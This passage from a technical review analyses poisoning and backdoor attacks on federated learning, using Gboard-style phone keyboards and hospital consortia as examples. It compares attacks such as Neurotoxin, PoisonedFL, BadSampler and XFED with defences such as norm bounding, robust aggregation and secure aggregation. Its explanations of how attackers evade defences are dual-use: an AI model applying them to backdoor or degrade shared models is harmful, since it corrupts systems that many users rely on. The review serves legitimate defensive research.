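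The gap was larger than that, because the 40 rounds come from the Reddit experiments. Qin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, and in the original CIFAR-10 experiments the attacker had 200 to 250 rounds. When they doubled the attack period to 100 rounds and used ten malicious clients, their results were in line with the original paper. This supports their explanation, but the test changed both the length of the attack and the number of attackers from the single-client test. The results show that Neurotoxin needs many poisoned updates, but not how much worse the same number of updates would do if they were further apart.

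Their own attack, DOPA, depends much less on how often the attacker takes part. With one client selected about five times, it worked on more than 90% of test images against most of the defences they tried, and against some of them it still worked after 2,000 rounds. The attacker teaches the model to recognise a pattern and also adjusts the pattern to suit the model. A3FL, an earlier attack that adjusts its pattern, reached 99% with plain averaging in the same test.

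These numbers overstate the effect of the poisoned updates. When Qin and colleagues added the DOPA pattern to images, it fooled a clean model 50% of the time. In some runs with Krum, the server rejected every malicious update and the pattern still worked on 40% to 50% of images. Part of the success therefore came from finding an image pattern that confuses this type of network even without poisoning. The attacker must also add the pattern to each image, so the method doesn't carry over to a keyboard backdoor that ordinary typing sets off.

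In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) had already designed an attack for an attacker who can send updates only at irregular intervals. Before sending an update, the attacker uses its own data to simulate what honest clients will do over the next few rounds. It then chooses an update that should still work after those rounds, instead of the one that works best immediately.

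They compared it with an ordinary attack under norm bounding, first with all the attacks in consecutive rounds and then with 50 or 100 attacks scattered at random over the first 500 of 2,000 rounds. The table gives the average backdoor accuracy after the last attack.

| Task | Ordinary attack, in a row | Ordinary attack, scattered | Planned attack, in a row | Planned attack, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
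| CIFAR-10, clients' data differ | 64% | 48% | 68% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10, clients' data similar | 71% | 59% | 78% | 81% |
| Next word (Reddit) | 11% | 11% | 28% | 31% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 28% | 27% | 37% | 30% |

The comparison between consecutive and scattered attacks is rough because the paper gives conflicting figures for the number of consecutive rounds. On images, the ordinary method lost 12 to 16 points when its attacks were scattered, while the planned attack lost none. Much of the apparent need to attack in every round may come from planning only one round ahead.

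Wen and colleagues also ran Neurotoxin with scattered attacks. Its backdoors lasted longer than ordinary ones but took a long time to plant, consistent with Qin and colleagues' later findings. Neurotoxin uses the global model's changes in the previous round to determine which weights to avoid. An attacker who missed that round also lacks this information and has to guess from its own data.

The planned attack failed against the Krum, Multi-Krum and median defenses, which it was not designed to defeat. Attacking in 100 of 500 rounds still means attacking one round in five, and only a large group of phones could do that under Gboard's participation caps.

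### Small pushes in a constant direction

When an attacker wants to ruin the whole model, defences such as norm bounding or a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values for each weight, can reduce each round's damage to very little. The small changes that remain add up across rounds only if they move the model's weights in the same direction.

Under the earlier formula, how far an attacker gets by pushing in every round depends heavily on the direction of the pushes. With $r = 0.99$ and pushes of size 1, an attacker who always pushes in the same direction ends up at a distance of 100. One who picks the direction at random each round typically ends up about 7 away, and one who alternates between the two directions stays within about 0.5.

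Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that earlier attacks wasted much of their effort by reversing direction between rounds. In a test on handwritten digits with trimmed-mean aggregation, they measured how often a malicious update reversed its direction for a given weight from one round to the next. For one attack, the rate was always above 35%. If reversals happen at random at that rate, a push in one direction lasts fewer than three rounds on average.

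The other attack reversed only about 10% of the weights per round for nearly 1,000 rounds, during which the model made many errors. That share then rose above 40%, and the model recovered even though the attack continued. In this attack, the attacker sends whichever update does the most harm in the current round. The most harmful direction probably changes more often once honest updates become small and irregular.

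The paper's own attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random direction for each weight once and keeps it throughout training. The attacker adjusts only the size of its updates. If the global model hasn't moved in the chosen direction, the attacker assumes that a defence is discarding its updates and makes them smaller. In tests on five datasets, the attack defeated eight defences and in many cases made the model no more accurate than random guessing, but the tests used far more fake clients than an attacker is likely to get into a system that trains on phones.

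This attack requires different capabilities from attacks that fit every update to the current model. The attacker chooses the direction of the updates before training starts and needs to see the global model only from time to time to set their size. Persistence matters most, because honest training pulls the model back whenever the attacker stops. Xie and colleagues report that the attack also works when the server selects only some of the clients in each round, so the same clients don't have to take part every time.

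### Using the past to catch a persistent attacker

A server can't distinguish a small constant push from ordinary variation in a single round, but it can over many rounds because random variation averages out. Suppose honest updates to one weight typically vary by 1 in either direction, and an attacker adds a constant 0.3. Averaging over 100 rounds shrinks the random variation to about 0.1, so the attacker's 0.3 becomes detectable. The gradient smoothing in the defence that Farhadkhani and colleagues analysed in 2024 relies on this effect. But averaging also reveals constant differences between honest participants, so it can't help the server tell a hospital with unusual patients from an attacker.

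FLDetector, a defence that Xie and colleagues describe, checks whether each client's updates follow a predictable course as the model changes. An honest client's updates should, because it computes them all from the same data, but invented updates may not. PoisonedFL's updates are consistent by design, and FLDetector doesn't stop the attack. Xie and colleagues then tried a defence designed against PoisonedFL, which looks for clients whose updates keep the same direction for too many weights. The attacker could avoid it by reversing a small, random part of the direction in each round, which hardly weakened the attack. Reversing more would make the attacker harder to detect but would also reduce the damage, so the defence still sets some limit.

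These defences are most useful where an attacker can most easily take part in every round. The server in a hospital project can compare dozens of updates from each site, provided secure aggregation doesn't hide them. Gboard phones take part rarely and anonymously, so a group of compromised phones could attack in every round without any one phone building up a record.

### Which goals require constant attendance?

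| Attacker's goal | Is attendance in every round necessary? |
|---|---|
| Plant a backdoor where nothing limits the length of updates | No, one falsified update is enough, preferably late in training |
| Plant a backdoor on rare inputs | No, occasional attacks add up, even with poisoned data alone |
| Plant a backdoor on common inputs despite norm bounding | Helpful, but many attacks close to the release matter more than an unbroken series |
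| Make the model confuse two common classes by mislabelling data | Only in the last rounds, because earlier damage disappears |
| Lower overall accuracy despite filtering | Nearly, because the attacker must keep up a constant push against honest training |

The third row is the most relevant to a phone keyboard, but limits on participation make it difficult for a single phone. The Japanese Gboard run completed about 79 rounds a day. If backdoors faded there as they did in the Neurotoxin experiments on Reddit posts, they would last between about three hours and three days. In the English run, a phone had to wait at least 561 rounds before it could return, which is longer than any lifespan in the Reddit table. The comparison is loose because those experiments had 10 clients per round instead of 6,500, but it suggests that one phone's backdoor on a common phrase would fade before the phone could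 renew it.

A group of phones could take turns attacking. It would need members only in enough of the rounds shortly before Google froze the model for release, rather than in every round of a 38-day run, but it would have to guess when the freeze was coming. Attacking throughout is the simplest way to avoid guessing. A dishonest hospital employee doesn't have to guess, because the hospital takes part in every round, including the last.

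## How much damage can a realistic number of compromised clients do?

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier work on untargeted poisoning attacks typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, used all of them in every round and let the attacker control 20% to 50% of them. For an app with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. In their own tests, Shejwalkar and colleagues used the shares they consider realistic for phones, which are 0.1% of clients for an attacker who poisons data and 0.01% for one who falsifies updates.

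### Results under plain averaging

They trained models on CIFAR-10, on FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits from about 3,400 people) and on Purchase (shopping records, which the model sorts into 100 types of customer). They split each FEMNIST writer's data among ten clients to bring the number of clients closer to that of a phone app.

| Dataset | Clients | Clients per round | Accuracy without an attack | With poisoned data (0.1%) | With falsified updates (0.01%) |
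|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The data poisoner gave examples wrong labels, either by a fixed rule or by choosing the label to which a stand-in model gave the lowest probability. To strengthen the attack, Shejwalkar and colleagues pooled the compromised clients' data and added slightly altered copies. A client with more data takes more training steps, so its update is larger. An average FEMNIST client has about 20 examples and takes 10 steps in a round, while a client with 20,000 mislabelled examples takes 10,000.

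The attacker who falsifies updates trains the model to increase its error, then scales the resulting update to suit the server's aggregation rule. Plain averaging doesn't limit the size of updates, so the attacker can multiply the update by a number as large as $10^{20}$.

The exact losses are uncertain because the paper reports inconsistent figures. The table uses those from the paper's introduction. The results section gives FEMNIST losses of about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 points for falsified updates, the reverse of their order in the table, and an appendix gives Purchase's accuracy without an attack as 81.2%. The models still worked in every version, which was surprising because earlier papers had argued that a single malicious client could ruin a model trained with plain averaging.

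### What a cohort of 50 leaves out

The models withstood falsified updates mainly because the server hardly ever selected an attacker. The next table compares the FEMNIST simulation with the Japanese Gboard run, assuming the attacker controls 0.01% of clients in both and the server selects clients uniformly.

| | FEMNIST simulation | Japanese Gboard run |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort | 50 | 6,500 |
| Rounds | 500 | 3,000 |
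| Chance that a round includes an attacker | 0.5% | 48% |
| Average wait for the first attack | 200 rounds | 2 rounds |
| Rounds with an attacker in the whole run | 2 or 3 | About 1,430 |

According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, one falsified update is enough to prevent any further learning under plain averaging. In the simulation, the model usually had time to learn a good deal before such an update arrived, but with a cohort of 6,500 it would have almost no time.

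Their measure of damage also makes plain averaging look safer than it is. They compare the best accuracy the model reached at any point in training, with and without the attack. If an attacker destroyed a model in round 300, the model would still be scored on its best accuracy from the first 299 rounds. That is reasonable if the operator saves every version and notices the collapse. But in a run like the Japanese one, the next attack would arrive a round or two after the operator restored a saved version.

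They did test other cohort sizes, with 1% of clients compromised. Cohort size had no noticeable effect, except that larger cohorts made falsified updates more damaging under plain averaging. Their conclusion that plain averaging is highly robust therefore doesn't apply to falsified updates in a system with Gboard's cohorts. This matters because they say plain averaging was the only rule real applications used at the time.

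### Limits on length and on data

The results for robust aggregation rules are much stronger. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about 1 point at realistic shares of compromised clients. Most attacks still lowered it by less than 1 point when the attacker controlled 1% of clients, ten times the realistic limit for poisoned data and a hundred times the limit for falsified updates.

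Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran training for 5,000 rounds while 0.1% of clients sent falsified updates, to see whether small amounts of damage would add up. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy with norm bounding fell by less than 5 points.

Norm bounding takes little computation. For a cohort of 6,500 clients, Multi-Krum compares about 21 million pairs of updates, whereas norm bounding measures the length of 6,500 updates. When the attacker controlled 10% of clients, norm bounding did about as well as the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 and better on FEMNIST.

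These results should carry over to large cohorts, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the server shortens every update to a length of at most $\tau$, gives all clients equal weight and uses a learning rate of 1. If attackers make up an average share $s$ of each cohort, then over $T$ rounds their updates can push the model by at most

$$s \cdot T \cdot \tau$$

on average. The size of the cohort doesn't appear in the formula. Over 3,000 rounds, an attacker with 0.1% of clients can push the model by $3\tau$, which is what it could achieve by controlling the entire cohort for three rounds. With 0.01%, the figure is $0.3\tau$. Honest clients would also undo part of the push along the way.

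In these tests, the attacker looked for the most harmful update in each round. Xie and colleagues later showed that such attacks change direction between rounds and so partly cancel themselves out. An attacker who pushed in one direction throughout would get closer to the maximum. But Xie and colleagues tested no share of compromised clients below 1%, so it is unclear how much a constant push of $3\tau$ would matter.

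Another simple defence is to limit each client's data. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the strongest data poisoning attacks gave each compromised client about 1,000 times as many examples as an honest one. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the realistic maximum, because a phone can't process more in the time available. With 100 times as many examples, poisoned data had a negligible effect under the robust aggregation rules. For plain averaging, the paper describes the effect as negligible in one passage, even with 10% of clients compromised, and as dependent on the dataset in another.

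In ordinary federated learning, the client's software has to enforce such a cap, so the cap restrains a content farm but not an attacker who has altered the software. Google's newer system could enforce the cap itself, because its training program processes the uploads.

### Fifty banks or hospitals

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated cross-silo training with 50 organisations, each using records from its own customers or patients. The attacker controlled a small percentage of these people, each of whom supplied 100 times the usual amount of data, all of it mislabelled. Accuracy barely changed, even under plain averaging, whether the compromised people were spread evenly across the organisations or concentrated in a few.

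This is good evidence about outsiders who pollute an organisation's records, but weaker evidence about a dishonest employee, because with 50 equal organisations, one that trains entirely on bad data has only 2% of the weight. A large hospital in the glioblastoma project or one bank in a group of five has much more.

They didn't test falsified updates in this setting. They argue that an attacker would have to break into a professionally run company and stay there throughout training. At most sites in the glioblastoma project, however, an attacker might have needed to control only a single workstation.

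### How firm are the 0.1% and 0.01% limits?

Shejwalkar and colleagues base their limits on two 2019 overviews of federated learning and discussions at a 2020 Google workshop rather than on measurements. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they probably knew what its security teams considered plausible.

Percentages are also misleading because populations differ so much in size. For Google's European Portuguese model, 0.01% of the population would be only 83 phones, which would cost about $2,000 at $25 each. Even 1% would cost only about $200,000. The price of phones doesn't keep an attacker below the limits when the population is this small, so the operator has to rely on attestation and on the difficulty of altering the software without detection.

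This uncertainty matters little for untargeted attacks under norm bounding, because the losses stayed small when 1% of clients were compromised. An operator who uses plain averaging cannot count on losses that small.

### Why backdoors need a separate verdict

All of these tests measured overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite leading defences, even though the same method hardly affects overall accuracy in an unprotected system.

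The one-number model helps explain the difference. If the honest data fit 12 and an attacker with 0.1% of the weight has data that fit 8, the model settles at 11.996. The attacker can't move it further because the honest clients keep pulling it back. Now suppose the model has a second number that matters only for inputs no honest client has. Honest training leaves this number alone, so the attacker's data are the only influence on it. In each round, they move it by half of 0.1% of the remaining distance to the attacker's target. After 3,000 rounds, it has covered

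$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{3000} \approx 78\%$$

of the distance. In a real network, different inputs share the same weights, so honest training would disturb the backdoor somewhat. But a small share can achieve far more when nobody else's data contradict it.

Some of the experiments in the previous section succeeded with shares of compromised clients close to the proposed limits. In the 2018 test on Reddit posts, attackers who falsified updates needed about 0.01% of the users, although nothing limited the length of their updates. The least frequent attack in *Attack of the Tails*, which used rare inputs, amounted to an average share of 0.03%.

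Norm bounding makes this harder but may not rule it out. In the main *Neurotoxin* test, the backdoor reached full accuracy after one client in ten had attacked for 40 rounds, which could move the model by at most $4\tau$ in total. An attacker with 0.1% of phones could move it by $3\tau$ over a 3,000-round run. The comparison is rough because the models and clipping limits differ. Honest training would also erase a backdoor on a common phrase faster than such a weak attack could build it, though a backdoor on a rare phrase might survive. The evidence that realistic attackers can do little harm to overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that models are safe from backdoors.

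### Attacks that break the defences

Later papers report far more damage, but with far more attackers. To test PoisonedFL, Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. The server selected 10% of all clients in each round, so an average round included 144 clients, 24 of them fake. That is one client in six, more than 1,600 times the 0.01% limit.

With that share, the attack defeated all eight defences. On FEMNIST with norm bounding, accuracy fell from 74% to 4%. On CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, it fell from 65% to 10%, the level of random guessing. The smallest drop in accuracy was 16 points, on Purchase with FLAME, a defence that filters out unusual updates. When Xie and colleagues reduced the number of fake clients to 5% of the number of genuine ones, the attack still defeated every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

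The formula for norm bounding helps explain these results. An attacker who controls one client in six can push the model by up to $500\tau$ over 3,000 rounds, compared with $3\tau$ for one who controls 0.1% of clients.

Xie and colleagues consider their assumption practical because an attacker can imitate Android phones on a laptop. But for the Japanese Gboard model, 20% would mean about 7 million fake phones, and each would have to pass attestation. The attack is more relevant to an open system that doesn't check its participants' identities. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it would be harder to carry out among banks or hospitals, which verify new members.

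In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) describe their attack as effective under the settings of real systems. They credit their list of practical settings to Shejwalkar and colleagues, but their list allows an attacker to control up to 10% of clients, compared with 0.1% in the original. Their experiments used 100 clients, of which 5 or 10 were compromised, and selected 10 clients in each round.

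BadSampler uses only real, correctly labelled examples. The attacker replaces the part of the training software that normally picks examples at random with code that keeps picking the ones that are hardest for a stand-in model. The client's model learns these well and gets worse at everything else. BadSampler is a client-side version of the data-ordering attack by Shumailov and colleagues. The resulting updates are hard for a server to reject because they come from real training on real data.

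With 10% of clients compromised and plain averaging, a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.1% to 39.8%. With Krum, a trimmed mean or FLTrust instead of plain averaging, accuracy fell by 9 or 10 points. (An operator using FLTrust trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction to its own.) With 5% of clients compromised, accuracy under plain averaging fell by 8.6 points. If the damage kept shrinking in proportion to the share of compromised clients, an attacker controlling 0.1% of them would reduce accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

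This attack changes how the program picks examples, which requires altering the training software. The 0.01% limit is therefore the fairer comparison, even though Liu and colleagues call the attack data poisoning and the attacker needs only read access to the data. Software attestation could also block the attack.

### Attackers who never communicate

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack that avoids the difficulty of coordinating a botnet. Malware infects many phones, and each phone computes its own falsified update without contacting the others. The phone trains honestly, then adds a push in the opposite direction to the resulting update. It estimates how strong a push will pass as normal from how much the global model has changed in recent rounds.

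In the main tests, the attacker controlled 20% of the clients. In a simulation with 10,000 clients, 100 of which took part in each round, a model trained on the Purchase dataset reached about 74% accuracy without an attack. The attack lowered accuracy by 40 to 73 points against seven of nine defences, while FLTrust limited the loss to 3 points. With 5% of clients compromised, the loss against SignGuard, one of the weaker defences, was 22 points instead of 73.

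The attack needs no central controller, but it assumes that each phone receives the global model in every round. A Gboard phone receives it only when selected, so without help from other phones it couldn't measure how much the model had changed from one round to the next. It could compare versions received hundreds of rounds apart, but Mouri and colleagues didn't test this.

They also reject the view that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. Their experiments don't settle the matter, because they tested shares from 1% to 30%, and even 1% is a hundred times the proposed limit for falsified updates. They also didn't test norm bounding on its own, the defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend. The effect of large cohorts is a better reason to doubt that plain averaging is enough.

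They recommend FLTrust, but results for it vary widely. Xie and colleagues reported that PoisonedFL cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65% to 11% despite FLTrust. When Mouri and colleagues ran PoisonedFL against the same defence, with a different network and only 50 clients, it reduced accuracy by about 6 percentage points. FLTrust also depends on the operator's own data being representative. In one test without an attack, accuracy fell from 74% to 62% when a single category made up 70% of the operator's examples.

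The table compares what these experiments assumed. Its third column applies each share to the 35.5 million phones available for the Japanese Gboard model.

| Attack | Attacker's share of clients | Equivalent number of phones | Attackers in an average cohort | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | 0.1% | 35,500 | 0.05 of 50 or 0.025 of 25 | 0.1 to 2 points with plain averaging (5 by another figure in the paper), at most about 1 with robust rules |
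| Falsified updates (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | 0.01% | 3,550 | 0.005 of 50 or 0.0025 of 25 | 4 to 10 points with plain averaging (2 by another figure), at most about 1 with robust rules |
| BadSampler (Liu and colleagues) | 5% to 10% | 1.8 to 3.6 million | 0.5 to 1 of 10 | 9 to 19 points on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging |
| PoisonedFL (Xie and colleagues) | 17% | 7.1 million fake phones added | 24 of 144 | 16 to 88 points against eight defences |
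| XFED on Purchase (Mouri and colleagues) | 20% | 7.1 million | 20 of 100 | 40 to 73 points against seven of nine defences |

These papers show that 5% of the clients can do serious damage and that 0.1% probably can't, at least to overall accuracy under norm bounding. They provide much less evidence about shares in between, which could matter for a small population of phones or an app with weak security.

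### Clipping and noise

Operators who use differential privacy already clip updates. They also add random noise to the combined result to make it hard to tell whether a particular person took part. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that changing one client's data can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy and gives an attacker who controls one client less power to bring about a chosen result.

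The guarantee weakens quickly when clients work together, because the factor for $k$ clients is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon = 1$, one phone can make a bad result at most 2.7 times as likely, but for ten phones the factor is about 22,000, which is no practical protection. The effect of ten phones among millions may still be tiny, but the privacy guarantee doesn't prove it.

Noise also hides a single phone better than a persistent group. Suppose a cohort has $n$ phones and the operator adds fresh noise to the average in every round, with a typical size of $\tau/n$ in any one direction. A phone that takes part once can push the model by at most $\tau/n$. Over 3,000 rounds, the noise in that direction adds up to about 55 times $\tau/n$, enough to hide the phone's push. The total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds because random steps partly cancel. A group that averages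 6.5 phones per cohort can push by up to 19,500 times $\tau/n$ if it always pushes the same way. This is far more than the noise, so clipping limits such a group more than noise does.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, so it rules out Multi-Krum and many other defences. A trimmed mean needs every client's value for each weight, and FLTrust compares each client's update with the operator's own update.

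Newer defences often need even more information. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defends against attackers who behave honestly in some rounds and send poisoned updates in others. The server groups similar updates and keeps those that resemble updates from at least two clients it knows to be honest. A hospital project could do this if it had two trusted members and let the server see each update, but a phone system that uses secure aggregation could not, because secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server.

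Some defences can work with sums. FLCert, one of the eight that PoisonedFL defeated, divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model with each group and takes a majority vote among the models, so in principle the server needs only each group's sum. But voting helps only if most groups have few or no attackers, and if even 0.1% of millions of phones were compromised, every large group would contain some of them.

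Clipping is compatible with secure aggregation, but the phone has to do it, because the server can't see individual updates to measure them. Clipping on the phone is enough against data poisoning, where the genuine software trains on bad data and clips the result as usual. But an attacker who has altered the software can skip the clipping, and the server would then add an update of any length to the sum, as it would under plain averaging. The reassuring results for falsified updates under norm bounding therefore apply only if something outside the attacker's control enforces the limit.

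An operator could require each phone to prove cryptographically that its update's norm is small enough, or clip the updates inside a trusted execution environment before combining them. Google's newer system avoids the problem because its training program computes every update and can clip each one without revealing it.
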